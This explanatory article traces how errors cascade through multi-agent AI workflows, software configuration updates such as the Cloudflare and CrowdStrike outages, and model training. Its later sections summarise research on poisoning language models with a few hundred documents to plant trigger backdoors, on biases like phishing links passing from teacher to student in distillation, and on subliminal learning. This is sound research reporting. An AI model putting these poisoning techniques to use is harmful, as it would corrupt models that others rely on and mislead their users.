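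Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three of Alibaba's Qwen models, mainly on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly the error affected the final answer. REPA's predicted ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured one (0.84, 0.85 and 0.83 for the three models). Direct regression, which predicts the final error from the source error without accounting for the agents in between, averaged 0.47 (0.58, 0.46 and 0.36).

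That comparison somewhat favors REPA. For each workflow, the direct regression fits a single formula to errors that went to every agent and errors that went to only one, and its input doesn't distinguish them, whereas REPA uses information about where the error entered. A regression with the same information might close much of the gap, but the paper does not include one. The observer also saw a description of what the researchers had planted, with an instruction to ignore it.

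REPA is much better at ranking than at predicting sizes. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on scores that run from 0 to 1, barely better than the 0.25 to 0.26 of direct regression. Across the ten question sets in the researchers' benchmark, the rank correlation averaged 0.81, but the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. For photosynthesis, the correlation was 0.82 and the average error was 0.39. An engineer could use these predictions to decide which of two workflows to worry about, but not to estimate how much damage an error would do.

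In the same experiments, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on where the error entered. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the six workflows, when every agent that read the shared task input received the same false information, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. The largest model was the most accurate on clean inputs but still lost 21 to 33 points, depending on the workflow, when the error was in the shared input.

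This agrees with what happened to plain false messages in the six frameworks. An error that enters at one ordinary agent usually stays small. An error in the shared brief reaches every agent before the first message, so the links between agents hardly matter, and no agent has a clean copy to compare it with.

### What the figures 17.2 and 4.4 measure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google and MIT, reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under central coordination. The 17.2 figure does not mean that one mistake turns into seventeen.

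The latest version of the study covers 260 configurations of nine models, six benchmarks and five arrangements of agents. Independent agents work alone, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them. Centralised agents report to an orchestrator that assigns the work and checks the results. Decentralised agents debate as equals, and a hybrid arrangement combines an orchestrator with some direct messages between workers. Each arrangement had the same computing budget as a single agent.

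Kim and colleagues define two measures of error amplification. The first is the group's failure rate divided by a single agent's, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The second, which produces the well-known figures, uses the tokens (chunks of text) in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra computation coordination failures cause. The table shows the second measure beside the average success rates. The last column is calculated from those averages, so it differs slightly from the study's range.

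| Arrangement | Amplification from logs | Success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Central | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Independent agents failed only 18% more often than a single agent, and it is unclear what the 17.2 figure means for them. They took only 58% more turns than a single agent and had a recorded coordination failure rate of 0%. Because they exchange no messages and don't read each other's output, an error cannot cascade from one agent to another.

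A ratio of failure probabilities could not be that large in any case, as Banu (2026) argues in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*. If n agents each do one part of a task and fail with probability p, and the whole task fails if any part does, the chance that the task fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, np. The ratio of that chance to a single agent's p is therefore at most n. If a central reviewer catches a share d of the errors, the limit falls to n(1 − d).

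For example, if three agents each fail 10% of the time, the task fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, which is 2.71 times the rate for one agent. A reviewer who catches half the errors lowers that ratio to 1.43. A ratio of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents, but the main comparison used no more than four. A single agent in the study failed 53.4% of the time, so the average failure rate could not even have doubled without exceeding 100%.

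Banu was working from a definition of 17.2 as a ratio of error rates, and thought the figures supported the ordering of the arrangements but warned against reading them literally. That warning is more important under the newer definition, because the figures are no longer presented as counts of failures.

The error amplification figures did not predict performance very well either. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 configurations, and the amplification figure had no significant effect on success once they accounted for the other measures (p = 0.658). The product of this figure and the single agent's success rate had a p-value of 0.022, but it was no longer significant after they corrected for testing many terms at once. This doesn't prove that error amplification is harmless, because the study assigns each arrangement one figure and uses it for every task. The regression therefore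 includes only five different amplification values and can hardly separate their effect from that of other differences between the arrangements.

The study's breakdown of errors by type is better evidence that a coordinator helps. The rate of contradictions fell from 16.8% with independent agents to 9.1% with central coordination. Omissions of information that an agent had already established fell from 24.1% to 8.3%, and accumulated numerical errors fell from 23.2% to 18.3%. These reductions are worthwhile, but the numerical one is small, and the error that the manufacturer's agents passed on was a wrong number.

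Although the centrally coordinated groups made fewer errors of these types, they were no more successful than a single agent overall, and results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations separately, central coordination raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, it cut the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. The study's best-supported finding is that extra agents bring diminishing returns once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. A retitled version of the paper takes its name from this finding, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

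## How does one faulty update stop thousands of organisations?

In a network of agents, an error spreads only if one agent after another adopts it. Software that automatically loads a configuration file skips that step, so a faulty file takes effect on every machine that receives it. A single update service can supply thousands or even millions of machines, so one mistake there can reach them all within minutes.

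None of the cases below with a published cause began with a model's mistake, but they are relevant to AI errors because AI systems depend on the same kinds of update. Cloudflare's faulty file provided input to a machine-learning model, and three bugs at Anthropic made a language model's answers worse.

### How a permissions change stopped Cloudflare's network

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. The company estimates that roughly 20% of websites use its services, according to Krebs on Security (2025). On 18 November 2025, most of the core traffic through this network failed, on and off, for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed explanation that evening, with times in UTC.

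The first step, harmless in itself, came at 11:05, when engineers changed the permissions on a database as part of work to stop one user's bad query from affecting others. The database stores its data in pieces on many machines and gives users a combined view of them. Before the change, users who listed the columns saw only those in the combined view. Afterwards, they also saw the same columns from the underlying tables.

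One program used such a list to build the *feature file* for Cloudflare's bot detector. The detector is a machine-learning model that estimates whether a request comes from a person or an automated program, and a feature is one trait of the request that the model uses. The program's query named a table but not a database, because the engineers had assumed only the combined view would appear. The query now returned more than twice as many rows, and the program wrote the duplicates into the file as extra features.

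The software that runs the detector sets aside memory for up to 200 features and normally uses about 60. The new file had more than 200. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, but doubling 60 gives only 120, and the company does not explain the rest of the increase.)

Cloudflare's systems then sent the file to every machine on the network. The newer version of the company's proxy, the program that handles each request, checked the number of features in the file and found too many. The engineers hadn't programmed it to keep running after that error, so it crashed and visitors got an error page.

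The check detected the fault, but it ran separately on every machine after the file had arrived, and its only response was to crash. If Cloudflare had run the same check once before sending the file out, it could have blocked the file and kept the previous one.

The crash also took down other Cloudflare services that relied on the proxy, including the login page for the company's control panel. After engineers restored a good file, a backlog of login attempts and automatic retries overloaded the control panel, slowing it for most of another hour.

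### Error pages and silent zeros

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy to the new one at the time, and the two failed differently. The old proxy failed silently, giving every request a bot score of zero without returning any errors. Customers with rules to block bots would have blocked large numbers of real visitors, while customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

The silent failure did less harm that day. At 13:05, Cloudflare reduced the damage by moving two of its internal services back to an older version of the proxy, which had the same fault but milder effects. But this doesn't make silent failure the safer design, because a crash is easier to notice. An automated test detected the outage three minutes after the first errors. If every machine had returned zeros instead, most sites would have stayed up, but a shop with a blocking rule might have turned away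 customers for much longer before anybody traced the cause. It was also luck that the fault made requests look like they came from bots. If it had made them all look human, it would have let every bot in without any visitor complaining.

### Why the file went everywhere at once, and why it misled the engineers

Cloudflare generates a new feature file every five minutes and publishes it to its whole network because operators of malicious bots change their tactics quickly. A slower release would leave the detector working from old information.

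By contrast, engineers were making the database change one part of the cluster at a time, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. If a third of the cluster had the new permissions, roughly one file in three would be bad. Every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, so the whole system repeatedly failed and recovered until every part of the cluster was producing bad files.

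The engineers at first suspected an attack, because an internal fault does not usually come and go like this. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. The first errors in customers' traffic appeared at 11:28, and the team took more than two hours, until 13:37, to become confident that the feature file was to blame. It stopped the automatic distribution at 14:24, and by 14:30 an old, working file had reached the whole network.

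Updating the database gradually gave almost no protection and mainly made the outage harder to understand, because each updated part of the cluster could produce a file that was then sent to the entire network. A staged release limits the damage only if the effects of the early stages stay within a small group.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called a sensor that monitors customers' computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024, an update to one of the sensor's content files crashed millions of Windows devices worldwide, as The Hacker News (2024) reported. The fault that caused the crashes was about five months old.

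CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a new kind of detection rule, which the company introduced in February 2024 to catch attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The rule's definition had 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

Nobody noticed that the rules had 21 fields but the sensor's list held only 20 values, because every early rule had a *wildcard* in the twenty-first field. A wildcard matches any value, so the sensor never had to look the value up. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases also used a wildcard there, and the first few real updates worked. One of the rules released on 19 July was the first to require a particular value in that field. When Windows next sent the sensor a relevant notification, the sensor tried to read the missing twenty-first value, accessed invalid memory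 and crashed. Because this part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the crash brought down the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's Content Validator, a program that checked such files before release, compared each file with the written definition of the rule. The new file passed because it matched the definition, but the definition didn't match the sensor. A better validator of the same type would have passed it as well. The missing check was a test that loaded this particular file into the actual sensor.

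CrowdStrike submits each new version of the sensor's code to Microsoft's certification tests. The content files it sends out between versions don't go through those tests, because they are configuration data meant to respond to new threats quickly. It sent out the July file without a staged release. Cloudflare replaced its file across the network in minutes once it knew what to do, but a crashed computer can't download a corrected file. Ten days after CrowdStrike's update, about 99% as many sensors were online as in the week before it, a number that normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

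### Worse answers and no crash at Anthropic

Both of those updates announced themselves within minutes. In August and September 2025, by contrast, three faults at the AI company Anthropic made its Claude models' answers worse for weeks without stopping the service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains what went wrong:

- From 5 August, the company's systems sent some short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long documents. The fault initially affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to how servers share work on 29 August made it much worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.
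- On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips began to make unlikely words probable. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.
- A change to how Claude selects each word, also deployed in late August, exposed an older bug in the compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code for those chips. A shortcut for finding the most probable next words sometimes returned completely wrong ones.

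Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and it happened to hide the third bug as well. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks and normally releases them to small groups first, but this did not catch the faults. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its benchmark scores barely changed. The bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users had been complaining since early August, but nobody connected the complaints to particular changes until much later. Anthropic corrected the misrouting on its own service on 4 September, a month after it began.

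A small share of bad requests can affect a large share of users. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If an agent makes 100 independent calls, each with a 0.8% chance of misrouting, the chance of at least one bad call is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. In practice the calls weren't independent, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. As a result, the errors affected fewer conversations but made those much worse.

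People eventually exposed these bugs, and Anthropic says it still needs their reports. That should worry anyone who feeds a model's output directly into other software. If an English answer contains Thai characters, a person may complain, but a program that stores answers in a database will probably store it without reporting the error.

### What caused the outages of November 2026?

A year after Cloudflare's outage, a cluster of failures in the United States raised the question of whether AI was to blame. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the main ones. Microsoft's email and Teams services failed for nearly a day from 12 November. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide on 13 November, and JPMorgan Chase's online banking and payments were disrupted for hours on 16 November. Apple's payment service, United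 Airlines and a classified National Security Agency (NSA) network also had outages that month.

The AI explanation took hold on 18 November. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three unnamed people told *The Washington Sun* what bank executives and the NSA had said privately to members of Congress. By their account, AI models had found large numbers of security flaws, and hurried attempts to fix them had temporarily overwhelmed the systems. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) covered the same report, but its headline expressed much more certainty than the evidence supported.

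Microsoft's outage has the most detailed published explanation. Microsoft (2026) blames a hidden defect in the Windows configuration of the gateway servers for its email service. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), the defect came from a July update and had no noticeable effect for four months. On 12 November, maintenance had cut gateway capacity by 14%, Teams traffic had shifted to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says its servers could normally have handled all three at once. With the defect, they stopped responding under the load, and the system automatically moved their traffic elsewhere. More than 80% of the affected gateway servers failed. If four servers in five stop and the fifth takes on all their traffic, it has to handle five times its usual load. The outage was therefore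 an overload cascade, and Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused it. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it affected 74 countries.

L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's network, blames the grounded flights on two types of router that could not work together. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that switching one circuit from copper wire to fibre made the incompatibility worse and flooded the network with messages. The failure spread to 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres. EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cites an unnamed person as saying that investigators had not yet made a final determination. The contractor's account does not involve AI or a security patch.

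Chase's outage is harder to classify. A bank spokesperson blamed a software bug, and an FBI official traced the failure to a software release that Chase had rolled out earlier that day. The release could have been a rushed security patch or an ordinary upgrade.

The explanation for the NSA's outage rests almost entirely on attributed statements. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to both the NSA failure and the bank outages. The strongest support for this theory came on 24 November, when Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed recent banking glitches on real-time patching in response to AI (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan has direct knowledge of one large bank, but his general remark about banking doesn't establish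 what broke at Chase.

Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), a fact-check published before Moynihan spoke, rates the claim about patches misleading, arguing that the official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict it. This argument is convincing for the FAA but weaker for JPMorgan, because "a software bug" and "a rushed patch" can describe the same event.

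Based on the public evidence, AI-driven urgency probably contributed to some of the bank outages and possibly to the NSA's, but no link to Microsoft's or the FAA's has been established. Nobody has published evidence that any of the outages began with an AI error. If the patching theory is right, the models' findings were largely correct, and the number of findings caused the trouble.

Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix independently had a 0.1% chance of breaking something important, the chance of at least one doing so would be 16% with 170 fixes and 75% with 1,400. These figures are only illustrative, because no single organisation installs every fix, but the number of outages could rise steeply even if each patch were as reliable as before.

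Each patch may well be less reliable than before. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, added that a model may find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else a fix will break. The person approving the fix, he said, sees a recommendation and not the systems it affects. If a model had also exaggerated a flaw's urgency or written a faulty patch, that would be an AI error that could cascade. It isn't clear from the accounts published so far whether this happened.

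Some of the cluster may also have been chance. John Herrman of *New York* magazine, quoted in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), said it was probably a "lumpy coincidence". In *Trust, but prepare*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) call AI's unintended consequences the most likely explanation, although they attribute the grounded flights to old copper wires in their own list of causes. It is hard to say how unusual that week was without a count of comparable outages in a normal week.

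### Which checks would have limited the damage?

After its outage, CrowdStrike introduced staged release for its content files. A new file now goes to a small trial group and then to successively larger groups, with a pause at each stage to measure its effects. If something goes wrong, the company withdraws the file. How much this helps depends on what it takes to expose the fault:

| Fault | What exposed it | Would a short trial on a few machines have caught it? |
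|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's oversized file | Loading the file | Yes, almost at once |
| CrowdStrike's twenty-first field | The next relevant notification from Windows | Probably, and quickly |
| Anthropic's misrouting | Careful comparison of answers | Unlikely, as the usual tests missed it |
| Microsoft's gateway defect | Peak traffic with reduced capacity | Unlikely |

The usual objection is that security updates can't wait. For faults that cause an immediate crash, they hardly have to. Let q be the chance that a file is faulty, c the chance that a trial exposes the fault, and D the damage the file would do if it went everywhere. Let w be the length of the trial in minutes and v the cost of delaying protection across the network by one minute. The trial is worth running if

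qcD > wv

The size of the trial group cancels out, because the damage avoided and the delay both fall on the machines outside it (though a larger group may make c higher). Cloudflare generates about 105,000 feature files a year. If one of them is faulty and a five-minute trial would certainly expose it, trialling every file is worthwhile when the outage would do more harm than running the bot detector for a whole year on files that are five minutes older. The files were already up to five minutes old, so the trial would raise their maximum age to ten minutes. A year of that delay is very unlikely to do more harm than Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019.

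The result is different for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, because v may be very high, and for faults like Anthropic's, because c is low unless the trial is long. Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests that run continuously on the live service, so that it can also detect faults after release.

Checking a file takes almost no time. Cloudflare plans to check configuration files from its own systems as strictly as files from users, which in this case could have meant rejecting one with duplicate rows or an unexpected size. Engineers often skip such tests on internal files because they trust the source, but a trusted source can still produce a faulty file. The test also has to reflect what the program that reads the file can handle, which CrowdStrike's validator did not. CrowdStrike has since added a check inside the sensor that stops it from reading past the end of the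 list.

When a program rejects a new file, the obvious replacement is the last version that worked. If Cloudflare's proxy had kept the previous feature file when the new one failed, the bot detector would have kept running with slightly old information. This creates a smaller risk, because a machine could reject new files for weeks without anyone noticing that its protection was outdated. Engineers would need an alarm that goes off when a file gets too old.

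Returning to an earlier version is more dangerous when the update is a security patch, because the earlier version still has the flaw that the patch fixed, and attackers may have learned about the flaw from the patch. If a bank installs dozens of patches at once and something breaks, it may have to remove all of them to restore service, then find the faulty one while the other flaws are open again. Installing patches in smaller batches makes the faulty one easier to find, but takes longer.

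Cloudflare also plans more *kill switches*, controls that turn off a feature across the whole network. One for the bot detector could have restored most traffic as soon as the team suspected the feature file, but nothing would then have blocked the bots. Some customers made a similar trade-off during the outage by routing their traffic around Cloudflare to stay online. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security that several prominent sites did so for about eight hours, and that criminals may have noticed and launched attacks while the protection was gone. A global kill switch also reaches every machine at once, so it needs as much testing as the files it is meant to stop.

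Steinhauer thinks patching is worth the disruption, comparing it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs before it collapses. That is a good argument for patching quickly, but it does little to justify sending a patch to every machine at once. A bank that first installs an urgent patch on a few of its own servers, even for ten minutes, would catch the kind of fault that crashed CrowdStrike's customers while giving attackers very little extra time.

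## How does a model inherit errors from data and from other models?

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing, and several language models have learned it from their training data. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it from old journals through AI models to recent publications. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of that path than for others.

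The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have arisen twice, by unrelated accidents. In a 1959 journal article, "vegetative" appears in the left column opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that read straight across the page would have joined them. Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 also used the phrase in English captions and abstracts. The real technique is *scanning* electron microscopy, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Both explanations are inferences, though good ones. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that the first began as speculation by Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent papers.

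Language models have learned the phrase. When Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete, OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense term, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error was still there in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers think the most likely source is Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but this is uncertain because developers rarely publish their training data. Completing a passage from an old paper is also an easy test, so the results don't show how often a model would suggest the phrase to somebody writing a new one.

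The evidence is weakest for the link from models to new papers. Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase by April 2025, and it became more common in the 2020s, as language models did. But the papers from 2017 and 2019 came before GPT-3, and later authors could have copied them. Retraction Watch reports that one paper, since retracted, matched an advertisement for authorship. Magazinov suspects that a model produced the phrase and that a network of fraudsters then spread it by plagiarising text from paper to paper.

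There is better evidence that other model inventions get into print. An analysis of nearly 18,000 papers accepted by three computer-science conferences, described in Nature (2026), found a sharp rise in references to publications that nobody can trace. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* covers a study of the names that models tend to invent for experts. Some of these names appear as authors on hundreds of AI-generated papers, articles and books. Later models can train on these documents.

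Human checks didn't reliably stop the phrase either. When it appeared in an Elsevier journal, the publisher at first defended it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the sample was bacterial cellulose, and later issued a correction.

### How much bad data does it take?

*Data poisoning* means deliberately adding examples to training data to change what a model learns. Training works the same way whether a bad example is malicious or accidental, so poisoning experiments also give some idea of how few accidental bad examples can affect a model.

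Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model, which would make larger datasets safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

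Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean text around them. 100 poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The models learned a narrow behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. The figure of 250 therefore doesn't directly measure how many documents it would take to teach a model a false claim. But the more general finding, that the number of documents matters more than their percentage of the training data, also held for two other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German, and the other made models comply with harmful requests.

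One reason may be that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Another possible reason, which I think is more likely to matter for accidental errors, is that no clean document contains the trigger, so nothing else in the data contradicts what the poisoned documents teach. A false claim about an obscure subject may also go uncontradicted, while thousands of correct pages contradict one about a famous subject.

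### How can a student end up worse than its teacher?

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it to make small, cheap models that keep much of a large model's ability. In the simplest version, the teacher answers a set of prompts and the student learns to reproduce the answers, including any errors in them.

*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a bias planted in a teacher model reaches a student model trained on its answers. The researchers tuned the teacher, Google's Gemma2-9B, on 10,000 examples. In the targeted version of the experiment, 25 of those examples (0.25%) were summaries of product reviews that included an advertisement for an invented company, Gibble. The teacher then advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its review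 summaries, and the smaller student, Gemma2-2B, did so in 76.9%. Neither model advertised on other tasks, and both scored about as well as clean models on a standard benchmark, so an ordinary quality test would have missed the problem.

The gap of 7.5 points could be chance, since the results varied by ±9.8 points for the teacher and ±7.2 for the student over three runs. But the student was also more biased than its teacher in the other experiments:

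| Planted bias | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements in review summaries | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Advertisements on tasks neither model had trained on | 5.6% | 33.4% |
| Phishing links in review summaries | 82.8% | 92.2% |
| American settings in children's poems | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Meat dishes in recipe summaries | 46.8% | 72.4% |
| Predictable random numbers in password code | 75.8% | 88.5% |

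The largest jump, on unfamiliar tasks, came in a version of the experiment that spread 50 poisoned examples over many tasks. Almost all of the teacher's 10,000 training examples still contained no advertising. But the teacher then wrote the student's 5,000 training answers and advertised in roughly 69% of them, or about 3,450. The student therefore learned advertising as the normal way to answer and also advertised on new tasks.

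That doesn't fully explain the targeted result, because a student that copied the teacher's habits exactly would advertise 69.4% of the time. The student may be exaggerating the teacher's habit by favouring likely answers. If the teacher advertises in most summaries, and the student can't tell from a review whether the teacher would advertise, then an advertisement is always the likeliest answer, and the student would advertise more often than the teacher did.

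The attacker had advantages that an accidental error would lack. The poisoned examples matched a task the student would later train on, and the student had no further training that might have weakened the bias.

### Later training can remove much of the effect

Most commercial models are trained in at least two stages: *pretraining* on a vast amount of text, then *instruction tuning* on a much smaller set of example requests and answers. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied text that enters pretraining through public comments on web pages.

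About 3.4% of sampled web pages had comments, 71.9% of the comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that 0.13% of all crawled documents would carry comments into the training data. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in the same training collection.

The researchers then pretrained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and instruction-tuned them on data with no poisoned examples. The table shows how much more often these models preferred the favoured company than clean models did, when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. The last column is calculated from the other two.

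| Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Instruction tuning removed most of the bias, especially in the larger models. With less poisoned data, the models kept a somewhat larger share of it, and the largest model kept about 21% at the lowest poisoning rate. That remaining effect was only 2.3 points, which is small enough to be partly noise.

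These results also support the finding that the number of bad examples matters more than their share. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model therefore trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. At a rate of 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. The poison rates differ by a factor of ten, but the token counts and the effects are similar.

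The contrast with the Gibble experiment is probably due largely to timing. Chaudhari and colleagues planted their bias during the teacher's tuning, with no clean training afterward, whereas in the comment study a whole stage of clean training followed the bias.

Later training doesn't remove every inherited error. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could still complete the microscopy phrase after extensive tuning, perhaps because little of that tuning concerned microscopes. Backdoors may last for a similar reason, since ordinary examples never contain the trigger. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor weakened only slowly. The largest model in the comment study had 1.3 billion parameters, so we can only guess that the downward trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

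### Traits can pass through unrelated data

An advertisement for Gibble is visible in the teacher's answers, so a filter designed to detect it could remove it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a stranger effect, *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the standard experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student, a copy of the same original model, on the rest. In the strongest case, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time.

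Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting point. A simplified version of their argument supposes that the teacher and student begin with identical parameters and that training shifts the teacher's by a small amount Δ. On any input, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each parameter affects each output. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's original shift is

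Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input at all, even a list of numbers, therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it was. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, and the result no longer follows.

Several experiments are consistent with the condition that the teacher and student must share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers would pass between an OLMo model and a Qwen model, and found no transfer in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill, counting the letters in words. A teacher trained to do this answered ordinary, unrelated instructions, and a student with the same base model became 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters from training on those answers. A student built on a different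 model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

But the teacher and student do not strictly need to share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small models and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student. This happened in 97% of runs when the teacher and student were the same model, with a median gain of 35.3 points in those runs. When the two had different architectures, it happened in 14%, with a median gain of 2.5 points. The effect across architectures is larger than chance would produce, but much weaker.

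Researchers disagree about how often this matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt it had trained on, but in only 12.9% without it, close to the original model's 8.9%.

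Feng and colleagues reject the claim about LoRA. They found that training all the parameters can also pass on the trait, but that this takes far more distinct examples. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model. The evidence now suggests that the effect is real but sensitive to how the student is trained. Even if the effect were strongest under LoRA, it would still matter, because LoRA is a very common way to adapt a model.

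In these experiments, models passed on preferences and a skill, which is quite different from passing on a particular false fact, but the results do show a limit of filtering. A filter has some chance of catching visible errors, which can pass to any student model, as the bias studied by Chaudhari and colleagues did from Gemma to Qwen. Hidden traits pass mainly between models with the same base, but the text may contain nothing that a filter could detect.

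### Why fixing the source doesn't fix the models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a flaw that passed from one model to the next. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The main cause was the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally gave higher rewards to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to answers without the personality, and OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to tune GPT-5.5.

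OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Although GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress the mentions, which changed what users saw without changing the model's parameters.

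Filtering the data took some judgement. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Snoswell and colleagues similarly point out that a filter that deleted every page containing the microscopy phrase would also delete the articles that explain the mistake.

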